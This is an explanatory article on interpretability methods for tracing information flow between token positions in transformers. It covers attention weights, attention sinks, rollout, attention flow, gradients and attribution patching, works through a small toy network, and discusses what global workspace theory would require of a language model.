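# Measuring information flow between token positions in transformers: what attention weights, knockouts and patching can show

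## How token positions exchange information, and what global availability requires

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) through a stack of layers. The model keeps a separate internal state for each token, updates it at each layer, and predicts the next token from the last token's state. A good prediction usually needs information from earlier tokens. After "The keys that the man left on the table", for example, the choice between "are" and "is" depends on "keys", seven words before "table", so the information that the subject is plural has to move from the state at "keys" to the state at "table". A token position is a place in the sequence together with its state at every layer, and cross-position flow is the movement of information between token positions.

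Researchers measure information flow between token positions to find out which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Lately they have also measured it to test whether language models contain anything like the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain. Both uses depend on what the architecture allows. The second also depends on what the theory requires, which is less clearly defined.

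### What one layer does

The state at a position is a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds a result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

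A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and bring in information from other positions. The second is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that transforms the state at each position.

A head updates position i in three steps. It multiplies the state xⱼ of every position j that it may read by a matrix W_V, which picks out what the head will copy. It mixes the resulting "value" vectors in the proportions Aᵢⱼ, the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each destination. Then it multiplies the mixture by a second matrix, W_O, which determines the form the message takes in the residual stream, and adds the product to the old state:

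new xᵢ = xᵢ + W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

If a layer has several heads, it adds the sum of their messages to the destination's state. Each head also computes its weights from the states. It derives a "query" from the destination's state and a "key" from the state of each candidate source, scores each key against the query, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one.

In models that predict the next token, the sum runs only over positions up to and including i. A causal mask sets every weight on a later position to zero. Without the mask, the model could look up the token it is supposed to predict. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that perturbing the state at position t can therefore affect only that position and later ones.

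The formula also shows why only attention can move information between positions. A is the only part that involves two positions at once. The matrices W_V and W_O act on each vector separately, and so do the MLP, the initial step that turns a token into a vector and the final step that turns a vector into scores for possible next tokens. A transformer without attention would therefore choose the word after "table" without any information about "keys". Elhage and colleagues give the example of a model with no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

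Because of the same separation, the attention pattern A determines which positions a head attends to, while W_O · W_V determines what it copies from them. A head can give a position most of its attention and still copy almost nothing from it if W_V discards the information there.

### Two directions of travel, and many routes

Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward through the sequence. An attention head moves it in both directions at once, because it reads from an earlier position and adds the result to the destination's state one layer up. Information never moves back down within a forward pass, which is a single sweep from the bottom layer to the top. If a conclusion first forms in layer 30 at position 5, position 6 can read it in layer 31, but the first 30 layers at position 6 run without it.

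Generated text can carry information from later layers back to earlier ones. Each token the model chooses becomes the next input and enters at the bottom of the stack, so a conclusion from layer 30 can reach layer 1 if the model has put it into words. This channel is narrow, because each token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries, while a residual stream holds thousands of numbers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) regard layers and tokens together as a partial substitute for the brain's recurrent loops. On their account, successive layers compute in series, and successive tokens close a loop from output to input.

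Adding layers also increases the number of routes, the chains of attention and residual connections along which information can get from a source to the output. At each layer, information can stay at its position or move through an attention head to a later one. Counting only the positions visited, with one head per layer, there are 11 routes from one position to another ten places later through two layers, and 352,716 through twelve.

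Real models have many heads per layer. For models made only of attention layers, Elhage and colleagues write the computation as a sum with one term for each sequence of heads. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 terms: one that follows the residual stream without passing through any head, 24 that pass through a single head, and 144 that pass through a pair of heads. Twelve such layers would give about 23 trillion. Most of these terms presumably matter very little, and in the small two-layer models they studied, the pairs that relay content from one head to the next did not play a large role. But we cannot determine which sequences a model uses from its architecture alone, and there are too many to check one by one.

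Information at one position can affect another position without being copied there. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" occurs early in a text and "Ada" appears again later. A head in one layer can add to the state at "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came just before it. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer can use that information to attend to "Lovelace" and copy it as the likely next word. The later head need not copy the information about the preceding word, which only determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call heads that complete such patterns induction heads, and found them only in models with at least two attention layers. A method that tracks copied content and treats attention weights as fixed will miss this kind of influence.

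### A network small enough to compute by hand

The measurement methods can give different results even with only four token positions and two layers. Call the positions, in order, B (the first token), S (the source), M (the middle) and E (the end). Each position's state is a single number. S starts at 1 and the others start at 0, and we want to know how the 1 reaches the output.

In each layer, a position takes the attention-weighted sum of the values it reads, multiplies it by the layer's gain, and adds the result to its old value. In layer 1 the gain is 2. M attends to B and S with weight 0.5 each, so it becomes 0 + 2 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 1. Every other position attends only to B, whose value is 0, and stays the same. In layer 2 the gain is 4. E attends to B with weight 0.5, to S with 0.25 and to M with 0.25, so it becomes 0 + 4 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) = 2. The other positions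 again attend only to B and stay the same. The output is y = min(1, E), which here is 1.

| | B | S | M | E | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrupted input (S = 0), after layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corrupted input in the last row differs from the clean one only in that S starts at 0. Every other state and y then stay at 0 too.

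The 1 at S reaches E by two routes. E reads S directly in layer 2, which contributes 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1. M reads S in layer 1 and E reads M in layer 2, which contributes (2 × 0.5) × (4 × 0.25) × 1 = 1. The mask permits a third route, in which E reads S in layer 1 and keeps the result, but E's attention weight on S in that layer is 0. The two active routes deliver a total of 2, but only the first unit affects the output.

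This simplified model uses the gain in place of a real model's W_O · W_V, has no MLP, and has no nonlinearity except the cap on the output. Its attention weights stay fixed unless a method changes them. Elhage and colleagues also fix the weights when they analyze actual transformers. They imagine running a model once to record its attention weights and again with those weights frozen, which in an attention-only model makes the final scores a linear function of the input tokens. Fixing the weights rules out influence of the "Ada Lovelace" kind, where one position changes what another attends to.

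### What "globally available" means

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988. He proposed that the brain consists of many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a neural version, in which neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting. According to Seth and Bayne (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, the core claim of all workspace theories is that conscious information is widely accessible, so that many "consumer" systems can use it flexibly.

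Content is globally available if, once represented, it can be used by many different processes, including for tasks not fixed in advance. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) gives the example of someone who recalls the name "Zhuangzi" and can then say it aloud, type it, reason from it, or use it as a clue to decipher a handwritten note. Deciphering the note is a task not fixed in advance, since the name wasn't stored for that purpose. Whether global availability amounts to having experiences is a separate dispute, which measuring information flow will not resolve.

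An item is available to a process if the process can use it, whether or not it is doing so. At any given moment, most of the processes that could use an item will not be using it. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, propose a neural network workspace with this property. The workspace broadcasts widely, but only the few modules currently engaged with it effectively receive and process the broadcast.

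Global workspace theory gives no agreed number of processes that a broadcast must reach to count as "global". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, compare three published lists of conditions for an artificial workspace. Two require broadcast to every module, while the third requires only interaction with some. They favour the weaker condition. If engineers gave a conscious system one extra module that could send to the workspace but not receive from it, they argue, the system would surely not stop being conscious. That seems right, but it shows only that a broadcast need not reach every module, not how many it must reach.

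Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, asks how many receivers could be knocked out of the human network before the broadcast no longer sufficed for consciousness. Birch sees no principled answer, because finding one would require already knowing which animals and which brain-damaged patients are conscious. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, cites a proposal that a small recurrent workspace with just two peripheral neurons attached meets the theory's functional criteria, and notes that the theory has no formal definition of broadcasting that would rule this out.

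Some theorists would reject any threshold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that "fame in the brain" comes in degrees, so an item with twelve readers is more famous than an item with three. Dehaene, by contrast, holds that information either enters the workspace completely or stays out.

Language models pose a further difficulty because nobody has a list of the processes that could use broadcast content. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, observe that a transformer may consist of many circuits of very different sophistication rather than distinct modules, and that it is then unclear what broadcast to all of them would mean. This affects how to interpret the evidence of broadcast that Gurnee and colleagues report in Claude, Anthropic's language model. It is probably best to ask which processes can use a given content, and for which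 tasks, and to treat "global" as shorthand for the answer, which will be long and varied.

Global availability, as the theory describes it, depends on how many different uses are made of the content, not how many token positions receive it. A hundred positions could each hold a copy of the information that "keys" is plural and all use it for verb agreement, which would be a lot of cross-position flow but only one use. Conversely, several circuits in higher layers could read the same content from the residual stream of one position without any of it moving to another position.

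### Four claims about flow

The statement that information flows from one place in a model to another can mean any of four things, and people often treat evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that information from one position can reach another. We can determine this from the mask and the number of layers, without an experiment. In the worked network, S can reach M and E, and nothing can reach B. In an ordinary transformer, a single attention layer lets information pass from each position to every later one, so the claim is nearly always true and not very informative.

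Information actually arrives at a destination when the state there depends on what was at the source. M is 1 when S is 1 and 0 when S is 0, so information about S arrives at M. E could also have read S in layer 1, but it did not.

Information can arrive at a position without affecting the output. E ends at 2, but y would be the same if E had ended at 1, so half of what arrives makes no difference. Real models have far more room for unused information, because a residual stream has up to tens of thousands of dimensions and a single head often works with 64 or 128. Information can therefore sit in a part of the vector that no later component reads.

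The final claim, global availability, is that many different processes can use the information. The worked network cannot meet this condition because it has only one output and one task. An experiment on a real model cannot establish it either if it tests only one task. If changing "keys" to "key" turns "are" into "is", that shows that the plural reached whatever handles verb agreement. Global availability would require the same representation to have other uses too, such as choosing "them" over "it" in the next sentence or answering a question about how many things the man left behind. Even when a representation has several such uses, each receiver may either combine the message with information of its own or, as He and Wu (2026) put it in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, merely forward an answer computed elsewhere.

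Information can affect the output at a position only if it arrives there, and it can arrive only if the position can be reached. But information can be available without affecting the output. If the next token after "table" is a comma, the information about the plural may have no effect on the output at that point and still be available to many processes that don't need it there. Measuring how the model used the information in one run can therefore miss that it was available.

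## Attention weights, read directly and combined across layers

Attention weights are the easiest measurement of cross-position flow to obtain. A model computes them on every forward pass, so a researcher only has to save them and plot them as a grid, with a row for each destination and a column for each source. A dark cell in the row for "table" and the column for "keys" means that one head, in one layer, gave "keys" a large share of its attention. It does not show that information about the subject has moved to the position where it is needed.

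### What a weight leaves out

The weight is only the first factor in a head's message, Aᵢⱼ · W_O · W_V · xⱼ, so a head can attend strongly to a position and copy almost nothing from it. A weight of 0.05 can still change the destination a lot if the value vector is very large. Two messages of equal size that point in opposite directions cancel, however high their weights.

The weights also don't account for the residual connection. They add up to 1 for every destination, regardless of how large the head's output is compared with the state it is added to. A weight of 0.9 means that 90% of the head's output comes from that source, but this could be only 1% of the resulting state.

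A further problem arises above the first layer, where the state at a source position holds information about other tokens as well as its own. In the worked network, M starts at 0 and gets its value of 1 from S. When E attends to M in layer 2, it receives information about S, but a plot of the layer-2 weights would show this as attention to M.

E's weights in that layer are 0.5 on B, 0.25 on S and 0.25 on M. All of E's final value comes from S and none from B, even though B has twice the weight of S.

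### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about how to interpret attention weights before transformers became dominant. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied models in which a recurrent network reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a state for each word. A single attention layer then averages those states into one vector, which the model uses to make its prediction. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions.

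They compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input. The second was leave-one-out, which is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the data sets. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

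When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This may be their most useful result for information flow. Attention weights tracked the importance of words fairly well when each state held information about one word, but much less well once the recurrent network had mixed the words together, as a transformer also does in every layer.

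For the second test, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The clearest exception was a task of recognising diabetes from hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis. For patients with diabetes, moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

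Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Finding alternative weights was also too easy. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so many weightings give the same result.

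Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. First they fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. On a news classification task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960, so learning the weights made little difference there and the weights could not explain much. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those patients less impressive.

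They then trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less from the original's than those found by the text-by-text search. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69.

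In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the attention weights were useful outside the model that learned them. They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The diabetes scores, in the same order, were 0.753, 0.404 and 0.503. The other model's weights did as well as the originals only on anemia classification.

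The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that models can make the same predictions with quite different attention weights, and the reply added good evidence that learned weights pick out useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that matches what the model did. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) records a later view that it also depends heavily on the task. Measuring information flow requires faithfulness, and a word can be useful for a task even if the model copied little from its position.

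### Correcting the weights

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed accounting for the size of the transformed vectors by replacing Aᵢⱼ with the length of the whole message, Aᵢⱼ · W_O · W_V · xⱼ. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists this correction among the responses to the problems with raw weights. For E in layer 2 of the worked network, the corrected measure gives 1 for S, 1 for M and, correctly, 0 for B.

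M still gets half the credit because the correction applies within a single layer, and M's value came from S in the layer before. Length also ignores direction, so two messages that cancel each other would both count in full. Contribution graphs extend this kind of correction across layers.

Brunner and colleagues raised a different problem in the same year, which is that other weights may produce the same output. E's final value is 4 × (weight on S + weight on M), since S and M both have the value 1. The actual weights on S and M are 0.25 and 0.25, which give 2, but 0.5 and 0, or 0 and 0.5, would give the same result. The first alternative would suggest that E gets everything directly from S, and the second that it gets everything from M.

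In any attention head, different sets of weights can give exactly the same output once the text is long enough. If a head copies vectors of 64 numbers, its weights have to satisfy 64 equations to give a particular output, plus one more because they add up to 1. With more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than equations, so other weights would give the same output. The model computes only one set of weights, but some of the differences between those weights don't affect the output. The part of the weights that can vary without changing the output lies in a null space, and one remedy is to remove that part before interpreting the rest.

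### Attention sinks

In large language models, much of the attention goes to the first position, which usually has nothing to do with the text's meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, plotted the attention of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and found that heads above the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. They called such tokens attention sinks.

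They attribute this to softmax, which turns a head's scores into weights that must add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to copy therefore still has to put its attention somewhere, and the first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it.

Xiao and colleagues discovered how much models depend on sinks when they tried to process very long texts by keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Once the first tokens dropped out, Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

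B is a sink in the worked network, and it shows that a position with no information can still be necessary. The attention E gives to B in layer 2 keeps the messages from S and M at the right strength. If E could not attend to B in that layer, E's weights on S and M would double and E would end at 4 instead of 2.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that Gu and colleagues traced attention sinks to key biases that carry no information and to the way softmax makes all of a head's weights depend on one another. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rises sharply around layer 2, exactly where that token's vector suddenly becomes much longer, and suggests that the long vector triggers the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also finds that such extreme values appear abruptly within one layer.

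Attention sinks may have no single cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies components that produce the sink in that model, and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of them. Sinks behave differently in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over many steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks in these models move or disappear between steps, and that masking the strongest ones does little harm.

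In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish a null operation, where a head attends to a sink to add almost nothing, from a broadcast, where the head copies a substantial vector from the sink to many positions. Plots of the attention weights look the same in both cases, but the value vectors differ. Suppose a head puts a share 1 − ε of its attention on a sink, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then the sink's value vector has length at most (δ + εV) / (1 − ε). With 90% of the attention on the sink and zero output, this bound is V/9.

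They found both null and broadcast sinks in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. A group in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position, varying only in strength. Setting a null sink's value vector to zero changed the model's final representations very little, but zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector changed them substantially.

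These broadcasts differ from the kind that global workspace theory describes because they are mostly the same whatever the image shows. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image, the effect was much smaller than when they inserted an ordinary value. The broadcasts are therefore more like a fixed adjustment than a way of passing on information about the image.

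In a language model, the causal mask makes this limitation stricter. The first position can't attend to later positions, so if every text starts with the same token, its state is the same for every text. How much of that state a head copies may depend on the later tokens, but the state itself can't contain information about them.

### Attention rollout

To deal with mixing across layers, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, has three steps:

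1. In each layer, average the weights of all heads to get a single matrix A.
2. Replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives half the credit to the position's own previous state, to represent the residual connection.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers together. Each row of the product divides one position's final state among the inputs.

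Multiplying the matrices is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each route from an input to the destination, then adding up the products. In the worked network, the second step turns E's layer-2 weights into 0.25 on B, 0.125 on S, 0.125 on M and 0.5 on E itself. In layer 1, S keeps half of its own state and M gets a quarter of its state from S. The route that stays at S until layer 2 therefore contributes 0.125 × 0.5 to S's score, and the route through M contributes 0.125 × 0.25, for a total of 0.094.

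B gets 0.594, M gets 0.063 and E gets 0.25. Rollout correctly includes both routes from S, but it puts B even further ahead than the raw weights did, because all the other positions attend to B in layer 1 as well. It doesn't use the values, so it can't detect that B is empty.

Rollout also makes errors because it assigns a fixed half of the weight to the residual connection. E starts at 0 and receives 2 through attention, so its old state contributes nothing to its final one, yet rollout gives the old state half the credit in layer 2. S never changes, but rollout attributes half of it to B in layer 1.

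### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same adjusted matrices but treats the weights as pipe capacities. An input's score is the maximum flow between it and the destination, which is the most that could pass through the network without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas in rollout each additional step makes the score smaller.

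S can send 0.125 to E by staying in place until layer 2 and another 0.125 through M, for a total of 0.25. B can fill all four pipes into E in layer 2, for a total of 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.5 = 1.0, the highest possible score. The method computes each input's flow separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1.

| Credit for E's final state | B | S | M | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-2 attention weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
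| Size of layer-2 message | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.594 | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Attention flow | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Actual contribution of the starting value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods that use only attention weights rank B first. Combining the layers solves only the problem of mixing, and the norm-based correction solves only the problem of values.

Attention flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the amount grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies it by 16. They estimate that the computation for rollout grows with the square of the length.

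### How well the combined scores work

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared each word's score with the effect of blanking out that word, using rank correlations averaged over 2,000 sentences. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. When they compared the scores with gradients instead, the correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

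Those are clear improvements over the raw weights in the last layer. But in the first layer, where no mixing has happened yet, the raw weights had a correlation of 0.69 with the effect of blanking words out. Rollout therefore helps mostly in the upper layers. On a larger pretrained model that classifies sentence sentiment, none of the methods did well. Their correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

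These models had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a model with one, both methods would favour the first tokens, because more positions can attend to them, and that users should correct for this. For example, if four positions have a causal mask and each divides its attention equally among the positions it can read, rollout gives the first position 0.26 of the last position's credit after two layers, 0.92 after 12 and 0.997 after 24. The share grows with depth because the first position can read only itself, so it passes no credit to other positions.

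In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) extended attention flow to models with a causal mask and added a correction for position. They describe the bias as favouring later tokens, which have more incoming connections. This is true of tokens as destinations, but earlier tokens have the advantage as sources. If all pipes have the same capacity and there are at least two layers, the flow from a token to the last position is proportional to the number of positions from that token to the end, inclusive. Dividing by this number in the worked network would reduce B from 1.0 to 0.25 and S from 0.25 to 0.083. B would still score three times as high as S, because attention flow ignores values and a correction for position doesn't change that.

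In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested rollout on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and a causal mask. The model answered questions about a paragraph, and they measured what share of each method's total score fell on the words that human annotators had marked as the answer. The share was 23.1% for rollout, 49.5% to 72.7% for the gradient-based methods they tested, and 73.7% for their own method, which turns down the attention to one token at a time and records how the prediction changes. Rollout also came last on images, where much of its score fell on the last two patches of each image, perhaps because of the mask.

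The comparison was somewhat unfair because Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for a different type of model, and it ignores the answer the model gives. The annotators' choices are also only a guide to what GPT-J used. Still, the gap is so large that relying on plain rollout for this kind of model would be unwise.

Depth creates a more basic difficulty. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 medical measurements, with one token per measurement and no causal mask. They used the Dobrushin coefficient to measure how much the rows of the rollout matrix differed. The coefficient is half the total absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows, so it is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have no nonzero entries in common.

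The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. In the deepest model, rollout attributed nearly the same mixture of inputs to every position, so it could no longer show which inputs each position had received. Predictions were about equally good at every depth, which suggests that the deeper models had not lost the information they needed.

The fixed 0.5 probably explains much of this. If all positions in each layer had the same attention weights, the coefficient would halve with every layer, reaching 0.125 after 3 layers and 0.00000095 after 20. The measured values are not far from these. Biccari and colleagues note that their mathematics does not guarantee this decline in every network, and they did not test language models.

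With a causal mask, however, if the rows did converge, they would all assign all the credit to the first token. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row is fixed, and the other rows would have to match it. A deep language model could then produce the same rollout for every text, with the first token, which is also the most common attention sink, ranked highest.

### What the weights are good for

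Attention weights are better evidence against flow than for it. If a head gives a position a weight of 0, as E does to S in layer 1 of the worked network, it copies nothing from there. A very small weight also limits what the head can copy from that position, unless the value there is unusually large. But this limit applies only to one head and one source. A head that gives 50 related words a weight of 0.01 each puts half its attention on them, and information from a source with a low weight can still arrive by another route.

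The weights also show directly where a head attends, which is sometimes what a researcher wants to know. A head that consistently attends from a repeated name to the word that followed it last time is a good candidate for an induction head, as Elhage and colleagues described. A head that attends to the subject whenever the next word is a verb might be handling subject-verb agreement. Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim that attention scores offer partial transparency seems right for uses like these.

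Collecting attention weights takes very little compute, so a researcher can scan every head in a model for such patterns and run the more compute-intensive experiments only on the promising ones. For "The keys that the man left on the table", the scan might find three heads that attend from "table" to "keys". To find out which of them the model relies on to predict "are", the researcher would have to block that attention in each head and see whether the prediction changes.

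## Gradients and graphs of contributions

Blocking a head's attention and running the model again tests only that head. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 144 heads, and testing each one at each position takes too many runs. Gradients estimate how much every state in the model affects the output, all at once. Attention weights don't measure this effect, so Jain and Wallace, and Abnar and Zuidema, used gradients as a standard for judging them. But gradients can give a score of zero to the only input that matters.

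### What a gradient measures

The gradient of an output with respect to a state has one entry for each number in the state. Each entry is the change in the output per unit of increase in that number, for a very small increase. For example, the state could be the one at "keys" in "The keys that the man left on the table", and the output could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". A single backward pass, working from the output down through the layers, computes the gradients for the states at all positions and layers.

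The output can also be the state at another position, in which case the result is a matrix of rates called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many texts to find the directions in Claude's activations that dispose it to say particular words.

A gradient adds up the effects of all routes between two points. In the worked network, raising S by 0.01 raises E by 0.01 directly and by another 0.01 through M, so the gradient of E with respect to S is 2. In a real model, the gradient also includes a state's effect on queries and keys, and therefore on where later heads attend. This means it can capture influence of the "Ada Lovelace" kind, at least for small changes.

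The gradient of E with respect to B is 11, because B feeds every position in layer 1 and E again in layer 2. E is therefore very sensitive to changes in B, but B is 0 and contributes nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the state's value, a method called gradient × input, gives 2 × 1 = 2 for S and 11 × 0 = 0 for B. These are the correct contributions to E, and none of the methods based on attention weights alone could find them.

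The output y is E capped at 1. E is 2, so a small change in E doesn't change y. The gradient of y and gradient × input are therefore both 0 at S and at every other state, even though setting S to 0 would reduce y from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate a problem with gradients using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though lowering the input to 0 would change the output. They argue that an input should get some credit if changing it alone changes the prediction, and gradients break this rule wherever the function has flattened out, or saturated. When a language model is almost certain of the next word, that word's probability is saturated in this way. Measuring the difference between two raw scores instead avoids this flat region, but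 there are others inside the model.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to measure the gradient at many points between a baseline input and the actual one. If x′ is the baseline, x the actual input and F the output, the score of the i-th input is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. For S, with a baseline of 0, the gradient of y is 2 until S reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average is 1. Multiplying this by the distance from 0 to 1 gives a score of 1, which is the amount by which S changes y.

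The inputs' scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice one approximates the integral with a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues report needing between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

The score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of S = 0.5, where y is already 1, the score of S would be 0. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text, but it is less clear what state would be neutral at a position in a transformer's middle layers. A state from a run on an altered input is often a better choice, since the model has actually produced it.

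Credit also depends on the path along which the inputs change. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the first goes from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. If both change together along a straight line, the first is always the smaller and gets all the credit. If they change one at a time, averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

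Integrated gradients are similarly ambiguous in the worked network. As S goes from 0 to 1, the direct route and the route through M rise together until they reach the cap, so each gets 0.5. If S stays at 1 and M goes from 0 to 1, M gets 0 because the direct route already holds y at the cap. The 0.5 is a share of the routes' joint effect, while the 0 is how much y would fall without M's message. A report of integrated gradients needs to state which of these it gives.

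### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces one internal state with the state from a run on another input and records how the output changes. It needs a run for each state, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron states for a text of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

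estimated effect = (state in the other run − state in this run) · (gradient of the output in this run)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This is a first-order Taylor estimate, which assumes that the output goes on changing at its present rate all the way to the new state. At S in the worked network, the estimate fails in both directions:

| Measurement at S | Estimate | Actual change in y |
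|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, clean run (S from 1 to 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted run (S from 0 to 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, S from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Attribution patching misses the effect entirely when it starts from the clean run, and gives twice the true effect when it starts from the corrupted run, where E is below the cap. Kramár and colleagues worry more about misses, because one can check a high estimate with an actual patch, but finding a wrongly low one would mean patching everything.

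They trace many of attribution patching's misses to attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one scores 8 higher than the other. The higher-scoring position then gets a weight of 0.9997, where the softmax is nearly flat. If patching a key cuts the difference to 0, that weight falls to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5. The gradient-based estimate of the drop is 0.0027, too small by a factor of almost 190. Attribution patching is therefore liable to miss the keys and queries of heads that put nearly all their attention on one position, which are often the heads a researcher wants to find.

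AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the weights onward. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes.

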